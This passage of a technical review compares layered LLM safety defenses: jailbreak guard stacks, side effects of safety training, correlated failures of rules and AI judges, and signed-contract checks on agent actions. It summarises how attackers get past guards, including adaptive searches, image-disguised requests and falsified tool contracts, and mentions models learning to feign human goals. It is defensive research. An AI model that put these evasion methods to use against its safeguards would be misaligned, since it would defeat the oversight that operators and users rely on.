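| | CASCADE | Recover-and-reguard experiments |
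|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the final tests | Five, all in typed text | Eleven, six of them in images |
| Tries per request and attack | 5 to 80 | 1 |
| Target models | Vicuna, GPT-3.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 |
| Text that the guards read | Requests and, in two of the three stacks, answers | Requests only |
| Safety measure | Average reduction per attack | Share of requests that any attack gets answered |
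| Harmless prompts | AlpacaEval and XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard |

How effective a defense appears depends heavily on the measure. Against the best single guard, Zhang and colleagues found an average success rate per attack of 17 to 20 percent, but an ensemble ASR about four times as high. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Doubling the number of rewrites in SemanticSmooth, which has the target answer several rewritten versions of a prompt, lowered the average from 23.5 to 22.0 percent but raised the ensemble ASR from 81 to 83 percent.

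Luo and Han do not report an ensemble ASR over their five attacks, but it must lie between the highest single-attack rate and the sum of all five rates. The ranges below are again our calculation from their tables.

| Stack | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5–11% | 7–14% | 0% | 16.5% |
| Utility | 20–29% | 16–24% | 1–1.5% | 13–19% |
| Memory | 43–55% | 57–70% | 21.5–22% | 57–71% |

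On this measure, the memory stack no longer looks much safer than the recover-and-reguard pipeline with WildGuard (43 and 49 percent on its two targets), except on GPT-5.4-mini. Both defenses screen only the request. The memory stack is weakest against ReNeLLM, which succeeded for 43 percent of requests on Vicuna and 57 percent on GPT-3.5.

The security and utility stacks remain much safer on either measure, probably mainly because of their output guards. With only the utility stack's two input guards, ReNeLLM succeeded on 48 percent of requests to Vicuna and 50 percent to GPT-3.5. Adding the output guards, which also read the usually undisguised answers, cut both rates to 4 percent. Zhang and colleagues tested no output guards, which they list as outside their study.

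CASCADE also uses different attacks. It has none of the images that left text-only guards with almost nothing to read in the other experiments. It also dropped CodeAttack, the disguise that caused most of the trouble for the decoder, because SequentialBreak was slightly more successful in the same group. Prompt Guard 2, with only 86 million parameters, stopped every attempt with two of the remaining five attacks, both of which use fixed templates. CASCADE is the harder test in one respect, because it allows many more tries.

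Refusal rates on harmless prompts are also hard to compare, because they depend so much on which prompts are used. The memory stack, which includes WildGuard, rejected 1.2 percent of XSTest prompts. With WildGuard as its only defense, Qwen2.5-VL refused 79 percent of the typed prompts from the much harder OR-Bench-Hard.

Even so, the memory stack may block more ordinary instructions than its XSTest result suggests. It contains only input guards, so it cannot change the answers to instructions it lets through. Its 10.1 percent loss of quality on Gemini must therefore come almost entirely from ordinary instructions it blocked, perhaps one in ten. That rate is close to the 13 percent of ordinary traffic that WildGuard blocked in the related study by Zhang, Guan and colleagues.

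The two studies are therefore consistent. Output guards make typed attacks much less successful, with moderate side effects, but an attacker who can choose how to disguise a request can still get many requests past input guards alone. Neither study tested CASCADE's full stacks against requests in images or measured their over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard.

### Costs that one measure misses

A single quality score can also miss serious damage to particular abilities. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defenses one at a time on six open models. The table shows the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that four of the models answered with some of these defenses in place.

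| Defense | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 7.5% | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| Self-Defend (checks the request for harmful intent) | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PriorityGoal (tells the model to put safety first) | 7.5% | 25.6% | 10.6% | 18.6% |
| Self-reminder | 21.0% | 3.0% | 27.8% | 18.5% |
| Self-paraphrase (rewords the request) | 24.1% | 31.5% | 31.2% | 19.1% |

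PriorityGoal was the best of the eleven defenses on DeepSeek, but it more than tripled the share of unsafe prompts that Llama answered. Self-paraphrase made all four models less safe. A defense can therefore do harm on its own, because its effect depends on the target model.

Self-Defend was the most effective defense overall, but it raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Mistral fully refused from 0.4 to 81 percent. For Llama, the share rose only from 5 to 17 percent.

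The self-reminder in CASCADE's security stack lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81 to 48 percent, but lowered Mistral's only from 55 to 54 percent. AlpacaEval, a general comparison of answers, might not reveal a loss like Llama's.

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It left GSM8K accuracy unchanged on Llama, Mistral and Qwen2, but with the filter in place, all six models fully refused 43 to 45 percent of ordinary user queries. Testing only mathematical ability would have missed this side effect.

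The extra computation that defenses require is easier to predict. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) stacked four defenses that protect an AI agent's stored memories and ran them on harmless conversations. Two of them called a language model, adding 1.5 and 3.0 percent to the tokens the agent used, and the full stack added the sum, 4.5 percent. Accuracy did not fall detectably, but the uncertainty was a few points either way, and one defense withheld at least one memory on 15 percent of questions.

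Before the reported runs, Bhowmik found that wrapping the defenses around one another had cut off one defense's access to the memory store, so it crashed on every question. The crashes made the mistake obvious, but a similar fault that only switched off a defense could have produced results that looked valid.

### When a defense changes the model itself

Guards don't change the target model, but many defenses retrain it or edit its weights. Training against one risk can change how the model behaves in unrelated situations.

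Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, examined 32 models, each with a defense against one of three risks: unsafe answers, social bias or leaks of private data. They trained 18 of the models by applying six defenses to three base models, and took the other 14 from the defenses' original developers. They compared each model with its undefended version on measures of the two risks that the defense did not target. They excluded cases with very low initial risk, which left 166 comparisons.

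| Models | Comparisons | Other risk rose significantly | Other risk fell significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the study | 97 | 42 | 37 |
| Released by the original developers | 69 | 41 | 8 |
| **Total** | **166** | **83** | **45** |

Chance alone would produce only about eight significant results at the 5 percent threshold, so the evidence that side effects are common is strong. The evidence that they are usually harmful comes mainly from the released models. In the controlled experiment, other risks rose and fell almost equally often. Defenses against bias mostly raised them, while safety defenses more often lowered them.

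The measured side effects also depended on the test. Training to remove unsafe behavior, one of the defenses, did not change how one Mistral model responded to direct requests for private information. But when the researchers tried to extract email addresses from the model's training data, the leakage rate was 60 percent higher than before the defense.

Ordinary retraining might have caused such changes, so Meng, Cong and colleagues trained control models on mathematics problems for four cases in which another risk had risen. That risk fell in two of the controls and rose less than with the defense in the other two. In each of five cases, they also found 52 to 165 neurons that affected the two risks in opposite directions. Keeping those neurons' weights fixed during defense training removed at least 35 percent of the unwanted increase in every case and brought the risk below its original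 level in one. These cases were selected, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

Developers often add a second defense to a model that already has one. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested 144 such sequences, using six defenses on six models. Let $M_0$ be the original model, $M_1$ the model after the first defense and $M_2$ the model after both, and let *S* measure the risk that the first defense targets. The share of the first defense's benefit that the second one undoes is

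$$\text{RRR} = \frac{S(M_2)-S(M_1)}{S(M_0)-S(M_1)}.$$

The relative regression rate is the share of the first defense's benefit that adding a second defense removes. A value of 1 means the entire benefit is gone, and a negative value means the second defense further reduced the risk that the first one targets.

In 57 of the 144 sequences, the second defense reduced the risk it targeted but increased the risk targeted by the first. This happened in 30 of the 48 sequences that began with a bias defense, 18 of the 48 that began with a safety defense and 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy defense. The counts include very small increases, and the researchers trained each sequence only once, so many individual results may be due to chance.

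The results for adversarial safety training after a defense against bias are too consistent for that explanation. In all twelve cases, the training undid between 19 and 72 percent of the earlier benefit. Other results depended on the model. Training a small Gemma model to forget private data undid 70 percent of an earlier safety gain. On a larger Gemma, the same sequence lowered the share of harmful answers further, from 27 to 14 percent.

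Changes made for efficiency can interfere in the same way. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change: correcting facts, removing dangerous knowledge and compressing the model to save memory. Compression often weakened the other two. It was better to correct facts first with one compression method, but to compress first with another. General test scores were a poor measure of whether an earlier change had survived.

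### Filtering training data and breaking circuits

Two defenses inside the same model can also cover each other's weaknesses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models whose weights anyone can download and modify, so a user can remove any guard. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase.

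The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject, with no visible loss of other abilities. They also resisted learning it during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they answered questions about biological threats well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it.

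Circuit breaking has the opposite strengths. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, so the model does badly on these questions even when the prompt contains the answer. But further training quickly undoes this protection, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Models with both defenses resisted each of these attacks. They also held up better than models with either defense alone against attacks that supplied example questions and answers or manipulated the model's internal activations.

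O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on false information about biological threats. This often raised the models' scores on questions about the subject, although the researchers had expected it to strengthen the filter. They suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess the answers better.

The contract for filtering assumes that nobody supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt, and the contract for circuit breaking assumes that nobody retrains the model. If each defense meets its contract and neither disturbs the other, the combined model meets both contracts, so it is protected whenever at least one assumption holds. An attacker who retrains the model and also supplies the missing knowledge violates both assumptions, and none of the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood that attack.

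## Whether layers fail on the same inputs

CASCADE's combined reductions do not show whether two layers miss the same inputs, because that requires a record of which layers failed on each input. The best-known record of this kind dates from the 1980s and concerns ordinary software.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. All the versions run on every input, and a vote decides which answer to use. If the versions failed independently, a majority would almost never fail on the same input. By the mid-1980s, engineers relied on pairs of separately written programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signals.

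Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the task. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

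Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99 percent of cases. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, including two cases on which eight failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

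Programs from both universities contained common faults, so the shared mistakes did not come from a single classroom. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every input where the second did. Knight and Leveson explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code.

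Redundancy still helped a great deal. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote among three. We calculate that if the programs had failed independently, the vote's failure rate would have been about 0.000001, so the vote failed more than thirty times as often as the theory predicted.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for these programs, and a group led by NASA later found the same with 20 others. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI agents, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. It again found that groups of versions were more reliable on average than single programs, but an average gain does not establish independence. The students in the original experiment wrote their programs separately,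 sharing only the specification and one supplied function for comparing numbers, which is about as much separation as most developers of safety layers can offer. Anyone who multiplies the miss rates of separately built layers therefore needs evidence about how they fail together, not just how they were built.

### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected such evidence for layers that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as a command that deletes a database. The dataset contains 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a safe system should block. One layer is a set of 174 hand-written rules, each a text pattern that the software looks for in the proposed action. The other four layers are judges, language models that decide whether to allow the action. Three are Anthropic's Claude models and one is OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

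A layer can also refer an action to a human for review. Yang reports every result twice, once counting referrals as catches and once counting them as misses. In the figures here, referrals count as misses unless stated otherwise.

The rules missed 78 of the 560 dangerous actions, Claude Haiku missed 76 and Claude Opus missed 61. If misses were independent, Opus would share about eight misses with each of the other two. It shared 7 with the rules but 35 with Haiku.

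To express such results as a number of layers, Yang defines

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of dangerous actions that all the layers miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their miss rates. This is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate *g*, that would let through the same share. Two independent layers score 2, and two layers with equal miss rates and identical misses score 1. For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 12.2 percent and $P_{\text{joint}}$ is 6.25 percent, which gives 1.32. The second judge therefore adds about a third of what an independent layer would.

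| Pair | Median $\varphi$ | Range of $\varphi$ | Significant pairs | $n_{\text{mult}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0 of 4 | 1.86–2.09 |
| Two judges | 0.43 | 0.33 to 0.60 | 6 of 6 | 1.22–1.44 |

Counting referrals as catches changes the individual numbers, but the contrast remains. Adding judges raises the score only slowly, to 1.65 for all four together. Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. When Yang tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections of actions, its pairs with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34.

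A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an extra layer would have caught. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. If referrals count as catches, the gap shrinks to 31 against 21. Yang then added a set of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. The larger rule set caught the same 86 actions, because the judges had already caught nearly everything the new rules could detect.

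There are good reasons not to treat the rules and judges as independent in general. The rules come from Yang's own software, and developers had tuned them on one of the three collections and patched them after failures on another. On the third, which concerns cloud services and similar infrastructure, the rules missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions, so they would offer limited protection there even if their misses were unrelated to the judges' misses.

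Yang also ran a formal test designed to establish independence, and no pair passed it. Yang therefore found no detectable correlation between rules and judges, but did not show that there is none. On another research team's set of risky shell scripts, where every layer missed most cases, the rule–judge pairs were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

The contrast between the two kinds of pairs is still plausible, because a text pattern and a language model process an action very differently, whereas two chat models learn from similar data and may misjudge the same things. But only one rule layer in the study supports this comparison, so the study can't show which differences between layers matter.

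### Seven defenses around one model

Yang compares these results with an earlier study of jailbreak defenses. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, put seven defenses around Vicuna and used 100 harmful requests. The defenses were:

- a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text;
- a filter for anomalous tokens;
- the guard Llama Guard 3;
- a prefix that primes the model to refuse;
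- SmoothLLM, which answers several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority;
- two probes, which read the model's activations at an early and a middle stage of processing.

For each defense separately, an automated search looked for a fluent prompt that would get each request answered. The guard failed on only one request, too few to measure a correlation. Among the other six defenses, $\varphi$ was positive for all fifteen pairs, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75. The table shows the pairs with the lowest and highest values and one pair in between.

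| Pair | First fails | Second fails | Both, if independent | Both, measured | $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and early probe | 68% | 60% | 41% | 58% | 0.75 |
| Perplexity filter and middle probe | 66% | 68% | 45% | 58% | 0.59 |
| Refusal prefix and token filter | 60% | 35% | 21% | 28% | 0.30 |

Every pair let through a larger share of requests than the product of its two failure rates, by up to 17 percentage points. Two probes of the same network unsurprisingly fail together, but it is less clear why a perplexity filter, which does not use the target model's activations, should fail on the same requests as a probe that uses only those activations.

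### Why difficulty produces correlation

Defenses may fail on the same requests because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defense. Suppose half of 100 requests are easy for an attacker and half are hard. Each of two defenses fails on 90 percent of the easy requests and 10 percent of the hard ones, and within each group their failures are unrelated. Each defense fails on half of all requests, so multiplying their failure rates gives 25 expected joint failures. The actual number is 0.81 × 50 + 0.01 × 50, or 41, and the correlation $\varphi$ between their failures is 0.64.

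More generally, let $q(x)$ be the probability that a defense fails on request *x*, and suppose it is the same for both defenses. If their failures are independent for each given request, then over all requests

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(q).$$

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is positive unless all requests are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that this variation is enough to make independently written programs fail together. Yang applies their result to judges.

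To test this explanation, Alotaibi and colleagues grouped the requests by how many of the other defenses had failed on them, then looked for a correlation within each group. Only one of the fifteen pairs, the two probes, still showed a significant association after correction for multiple tests. That result was unstable. When the researchers took a majority of five gradings for each answer, three pairs were significant, and when they set the filters' thresholds on different data, the only significant pair was two dissimilar defenses. They therefore withdrew the claim that similar mechanisms cause shared failures. The groups contained only about fifteen requests each, so the test could also have missed a real association.

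If difficulty explains the correlation, the developer has no reason to conclude that the two defenses share a design flaw, and replacing one with a different type of defense may achieve little. Multiplying their overall miss rates is still unsafe, because in the example above 41 requests get through both defenses whether the cause is a shared flaw or a shared set of easy requests. A developer who knew how difficult each request was could multiply the miss rates within each group of similar difficulty and then average the results. The attack-by-attack predictions for CASCADE did something similar. A single miss rate for each layer doesn't contain the information needed to do this.

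Yang could not settle how many of the judges' excess joint misses were due to input difficulty. Estimates ranged from 32 to 62 percent, depending on which other layers were used to measure difficulty and how referrals were counted.

### Repeating the attack without a defense

Alotaibi and colleagues later revised their study under the title *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and found that the searches in the first version had used the same sequence of random numbers. Two defenses that blocked nothing could therefore face an identical attack and seem to fail together. In the revision, the researchers gave each search its own random numbers and ran the searches against each defense three times.

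They also added a baseline that the first version lacked. They attacked the undefended model repeatedly and found an average $\varphi$ of 0.62 between runs. The fifteen pairs of defenses had values from 0.49 to 0.65, and none was distinguishable from this baseline. Two different defenses thus failed on the same requests no more consistently than the undefended model did in two separate attacks. Controlling for how often each request succeeded without a defense reduced the pairs' average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17.

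The revised study also sent the same 800 attack prompts to every defense, because the earlier records showed only that defenses failed on the same request, possibly with different prompts. The perplexity filter and the early probe blocked none of the 800, the token filter blocked 7, and the middle probe blocked 30. The perplexity filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1 only because neither blocked anything. A high $\varphi$ can therefore mean either that two defenses share a blind spot or that neither has any effect, and telling which requires a comparison with the undefended model.

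The separate records did not predict the assembled stack's performance in either version. In the first version, 19 of the 100 requests defeated all six defenses other than the guard when the search attacked each defense separately, but a search against the six together found no successful prompt. In the revision, the success rate predicted from the separate records was 47 percent, but the rate against the assembled six was 57 percent. The reason for the reversal is uncertain because the revised search started from prompts that already worked on the undefended model and the filters had different thresholds. The zero in the first version does show that a failed search can easily be mistaken for a strong defense.

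The revision also tested four pairs of defenses as assembled systems. None of them let through fewer attacks than the stronger member alone.

For harmless requests, overlapping mistakes are an advantage, because two layers that refuse the same prompts block fewer requests in total than two that refuse different ones. The seven defenses' mistakes did overlap. When the defenses were tested separately, 60 percent of harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them, compared with the 81 percent expected if their refusals had been independent. But the assembled stack refused 83 percent, including 23 of 100 prompts that no single defense had refused. The refusal prefix and SmoothLLM both change what the model generates, so together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Combining the results of separate tests cannot reveal such refusals.

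### Conditions that could defeat several methods at once

Some common causes of failure do not vary from one input to the next. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for such causes among seven techniques for making AI systems safe, most of which are training methods. They argued case by case whether each technique would be vulnerable to each of seven conditions, but did not measure failure rates. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities, models learning early in training to pretend to share human goals, and judging an answer turning out to be about as hard as producing it.

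Three relatively cheap techniques had nearly the same weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The last two were vulnerable to the same six conditions, and training on human ratings was vulnerable to five of them. For example, all three lose their source of reliable feedback if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. By contrast, AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, shared only one weakness with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations. Both depend on the model carrying its safe behavior over to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore suggest more research on combining the two.

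They describe the analysis as exploratory, and some of the classifications are debatable. In their table, they list iterated amplification, in which a human divides hard tasks among AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Counting shared weaknesses also doesn't measure how correlated the techniques' failures are, because it gives a condition that almost never occurs the same weight as a likely one.

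Still, the analysis covers a kind of joint failure that the measurements above would miss. Yang and Alotaibi's group compared many inputs while keeping the layers mostly fixed. If a new model were capable enough to deceive every supervisor, the change would affect all inputs at once, and correlations measured on an older model would not reveal it.

### Why average correlation does not bound an attacker

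A correlation, like a miss rate, is an average over test inputs, but an attacker can choose which inputs to send and needs only one that gets past every layer. Even if two layers fail independently, some inputs will get past both as long as each layer has a miss rate above zero, because the share that gets past both is the product of the two miss rates. Yang's rules and Claude Opus had almost no correlation, yet seven of the 560 dangerous actions got past both.

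Attackers can also search for inputs that the test did not contain. In the revised seven-layer study, the perplexity filter blocked every request containing a particular string of odd characters and none of the fluent attack prompts. The guard let through 3 percent of attacks from the original search. It let through 19 percent of attacks from a language model that rewrote the requests, although this second attacker tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. Both searches adapted to the defense they faced, so even a test with an adaptive attacker does not limit how often a different attacker could succeed.

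McKenzie and colleagues (2025) reported in *STACK* that an attack designed against a whole safeguard pipeline had a 71 percent success rate, where an earlier attack had a rate of 0 percent. Yang did not test an attacker who adapts to the layers, and warns that a score near 2 does not protect against someone who targets the actions that every layer misses. Alotaibi and colleagues recommend naming the attack and the target model alongside any figure for how differently the layers fail, and treating a figure from a weak attack as the best case.

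## Agent systems in which software checks the contracts

A guard that judges the meaning of a text misjudges some wordings, and an attacker can search for those wordings. Software can also check facts about an agent's actions that don't depend on wording. When an agent is about to send an email, software can look up which user started the task, what that user allowed, which tool the agent is calling and which document supplied the recipient's address. If the software also records the source of every instruction, it can tell whether *Forward the invoices to this address* came from the mailbox's owner or from a stranger.

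Contract theory fits agent systems well because a behavior can be the record of an agent's tool calls, the requests it sends to other programs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines contracts this way. In its example, a customer-service agent's contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. Software can compare each refund with the limit before any money is sent, so nobody has to predict how the language model will behave.

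This is a checked guarantee, whereas a guard's 90 percent detection rate is an estimated one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "certified" to mean either that software enforces fixed tests on an agent's actions or that risk stays below a bound under stated statistical assumptions. A checked guarantee holds even when an attacker chooses the inputs, but it covers only what the test checks. The hand-written rules in Yang's study of agent actions were also exact, but they missed 14 percent of the dangerous actions.

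Exact checks can make an agent more useful as well as safer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added small programs that checked an agent's tool calls against the state of a database. The agent became safer and completed more tasks because the programs blocked calls that would have silently corrupted the data it needed.

### A calendar invitation under CONTINUITY

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) examines when several such checks together provide a guarantee for the whole system. It focuses on facts that get lost between components. Suppose a policy gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and an adapter then translates that name into a bank account number. If the adapter inserts an attacker's account, it can still sign the result correctly, and the operation is still an approved kind of payment. Each check passes because none of them verifies that the account belongs to the merchant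 the gateway approved.

Their contracts therefore have four parts, $(A_i, G_i, P_i, M_i)$. The first two are component *i*'s assumptions and guarantees. $P_i$ lists the fields the component must leave unchanged, and $M_i$ lists the changes it may make, with a test for each.

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Invite Ana to a call on Thursday at the time she suggests in her email." The language model reads the email and proposes an invitation for 15:00. The proposal passes through a memory component, a policy gateway and an adapter before a verifier issues a permit and the calendar service acts on it. Zheng and Yang assume that an attacker may control the model completely, so nothing the model writes counts as permission.

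The first condition is an authenticated origin. The request must arrive through a trusted entry point, together with a grant signed by a separate authority. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can verify. The grant names the user, the assistant, the task and the permitted tool, and may set limits, such as invitations only for this week. This condition would catch a task that began with an instruction in Ana's email, or a component that wrote itself a broader grant.

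Contracts are compatible only if the grant or an earlier component establishes everything each component assumes. The adapter assumes that the gateway has approved the invitation. The verifier accepts that approval only if it is signed with the gateway's own key and the gateway's output passes its tests. An invitation that skipped the gateway would fail this check, and so would an approval signed by the memory component.

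Context continuity requires each security-relevant field to stay the same or change in a way software can verify. The adapter has to replace "Ana" with an email address, so a trusted directory signs a statement that links the two. If the adapter inserted a stranger's address, no signed statement would link it to "Ana".

The fourth condition is that authority must not grow along the way, so only a new grant can add permissions. A value from an untrusted source, such as the time in Ana's email, also needs a signed release that names the exact value, its source, the field it may fill and a permitted range. Without this release, the system stops and can ask the user to confirm. This would catch an instruction in the email to share the user's whole calendar, even if the model had summarized the instruction and stored it as the user's own wish. Zheng and Yang prove that no sequence of summaries,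 memories and translations can create a permission that no grant contained.

Finally, the permit must apply only to the exact action approved. It contains a digest, a short fingerprint of the complete action, including the tool, recipient and time. The calendar service compares this digest with the action it is about to carry out, so a change to 16:00 after approval would invalidate the permit. This check prevents the kind of mismatch that the spider pipeline allowed between the text the guard judged and the message the target model answered. *PACE* (2026) similarly freezes a tool call's arguments before checking them.

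The theorem in the paper requires two conditions beyond these five. First, the calendar service must check immediately before acting that the permit is still valid and unused, because the user may have withdrawn the grant in the meantime, or a retry might send the invitation twice. Such facts become available only at the last moment, which is also the basis of the three-layer argument by Bensalem and colleagues. Second, the agent must have no unguarded way to achieve the same effect, such as sending the invitation from a web browser.

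If all seven conditions hold and nobody can forge a signature or find two actions with the same digest, every protected action has a complete chain of evidence leading back to a grant. The proof also assumes that the grant issuer, the directory, the verifier and a few other trusted parts are honest. It follows the chain step by step, much like the earlier proof for parts from different suppliers.

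### How Zheng and Yang tested it

Zheng and Yang tested a prototype against 32 kinds of fault, such as a lost source label, a swapped destination or a reused permit. They created each fault in four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), which gave 128 cases, and tested 20 variations of each case, for a total of 2,560 attacks. The tests used no language model and started from the harmful action or altered record itself, so a model's refusals could not improve the results.

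| System | Cases stopped, of 128 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 0 | 100% |
| Policy gateway | 4 | 96.9% |
| Gateway that also checks sources | 20 | 84.4% |
| Permit bound to the exact action | 24 | 81.3% |
| Gateway and permit | 44 | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 128 | 0% |

The gateway and permit together left 84 cases open, largely because neither checks what the adapter does between them. If the adapter alters the action, the permit protects the altered version.

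The success rates match the share of cases each system missed, so the 20 variations never changed an outcome. The 2,560 attacks therefore amount to 128 tests, and the same people designed the faults and the checks. The zero success rate shows that the prototype enforces its specification in the cases its developers thought of. Zheng and Yang say that it does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

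The prototype also completed all 700 harmless tasks, 300 of which used an outside value with a release. It held back all 200 tasks in which a release was missing. These figures are weak evidence about over-refusal in practice, because the test generator supplied the evidence that every harmless task needed. In a real deployment, someone has to produce the releases and directory statements. The checks are fast, with a median of about 7 milliseconds from the first step to the finished action, excluding the model and the network.

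Without source tracking for individual fields, 24 previously blocked cases succeeded. The same number succeeded when the agent had an unguarded route. Removing the check on growing authority let none succeed, because other checks rejected the same changes. A developer who judged each check by removing it alone would wrongly conclude that this one was useless, since it may become necessary if another check is removed.

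### When the tool descriptions are false

A check is only as reliable as the information it uses. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) studies a gate that decides which tools an agent can see. Each tool has a contract that lists what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it requires. The gate finds the most efficient route to the user's goal and shows the agent only the next tool on that route. If that tool is dangerous, the gate shows it only if it has been authorized. The model cannot call hidden tools, even if it obeys every malicious instruction.

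An attacker can get around this by corrupting a contract so that the gate exposes a dangerous tool, without having to persuade the model. Iyer and Babu found that a false risk label alone usually achieves little, because the gate considers risk only for tools that are already on the route. False statements about what a tool needs and produces are more serious because they determine the route.

Their defense, ContractGuard, adds three checks. The first accepts a contract only from a trusted signer, and otherwise uses a trusted reference copy. The second compares the four fields with that copy even when the signature is valid. The third examines what the tool produced and discards any effect not declared in the contract. The table shows how often an attack succeeded in four test scenarios as the checks were added.

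| What was false | No checks | First check | First two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A contract from an untrusted signer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A trusted signer's contract that claimed too much | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The tool's behavior, with a correct contract | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Iyer and Babu also searched all 256 combinations of changes in their attack model for each of eight dangerous tools. Every partial version of the defense failed against at least one combination, but no combination defeated all three checks together. The search had earlier exposed a gap in the second check, which at first covered too few fields. An exhaustive search verifies a guarantee only for the changes included in the attack model.

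They then ran two of the attacks on six models: Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, two Amazon Nova models and GPT-OSS-120B. Without ContractGuard, one attack succeeded in 100 percent of trials and the other in 88 percent, with identical results for every model. With all three checks, both rates were zero. The second attack's rate was 88 percent because the agent could legitimately use one of the eight tools for its task, so using that tool did not count as a successful attack. The models may have complied partly because the gate had left them hardly any other tool to choose.

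The defense depends on the reference copies. If an attacker replaces them, ContractGuard will overwrite honest contracts with the attacker's versions. The third check happens after the tool has run, so it can stop an undeclared effect from unlocking further tools but cannot undo the effect itself, such as a sent email.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Many requirements for an agent are not exact enough for such checks. A financial adviser's software can enforce a spending limit, but a professional tone is a matter of judgment. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines both kinds of requirement in one contract. The agent must follow hard rules at every step, but it may briefly break soft rules if it recovers, for example after the software asks the model to revise its answer.

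Let $C_{\text{hard}}(t)$ and $C_{\text{soft}}(t)$ be the shares of hard and soft rules that hold at step *t*. An agent satisfies the contract at level $(p, \delta, k)$ if, given that its starting conditions hold,

$$P\big(C_{\text{hard}}(t) = 1 \text{ at every step}\big) \ge p,$$

$$P\big(\text{whenever } C_{\text{soft}} < 1-\delta,\ \text{it returns to at least } 1-\delta \text{ within } k \text{ steps}\big) \ge p.$$

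With ten soft rules and $\delta = 0.1$, the agent may break one rule at a time indefinitely, but if it breaks two at once, it has *k* steps to recover. In Bhardwaj's definition, $\delta$ is the tolerated deviation and the contract has no separate confidence term, although Bensalem and colleagues describe $1-\delta$ as a confidence level.

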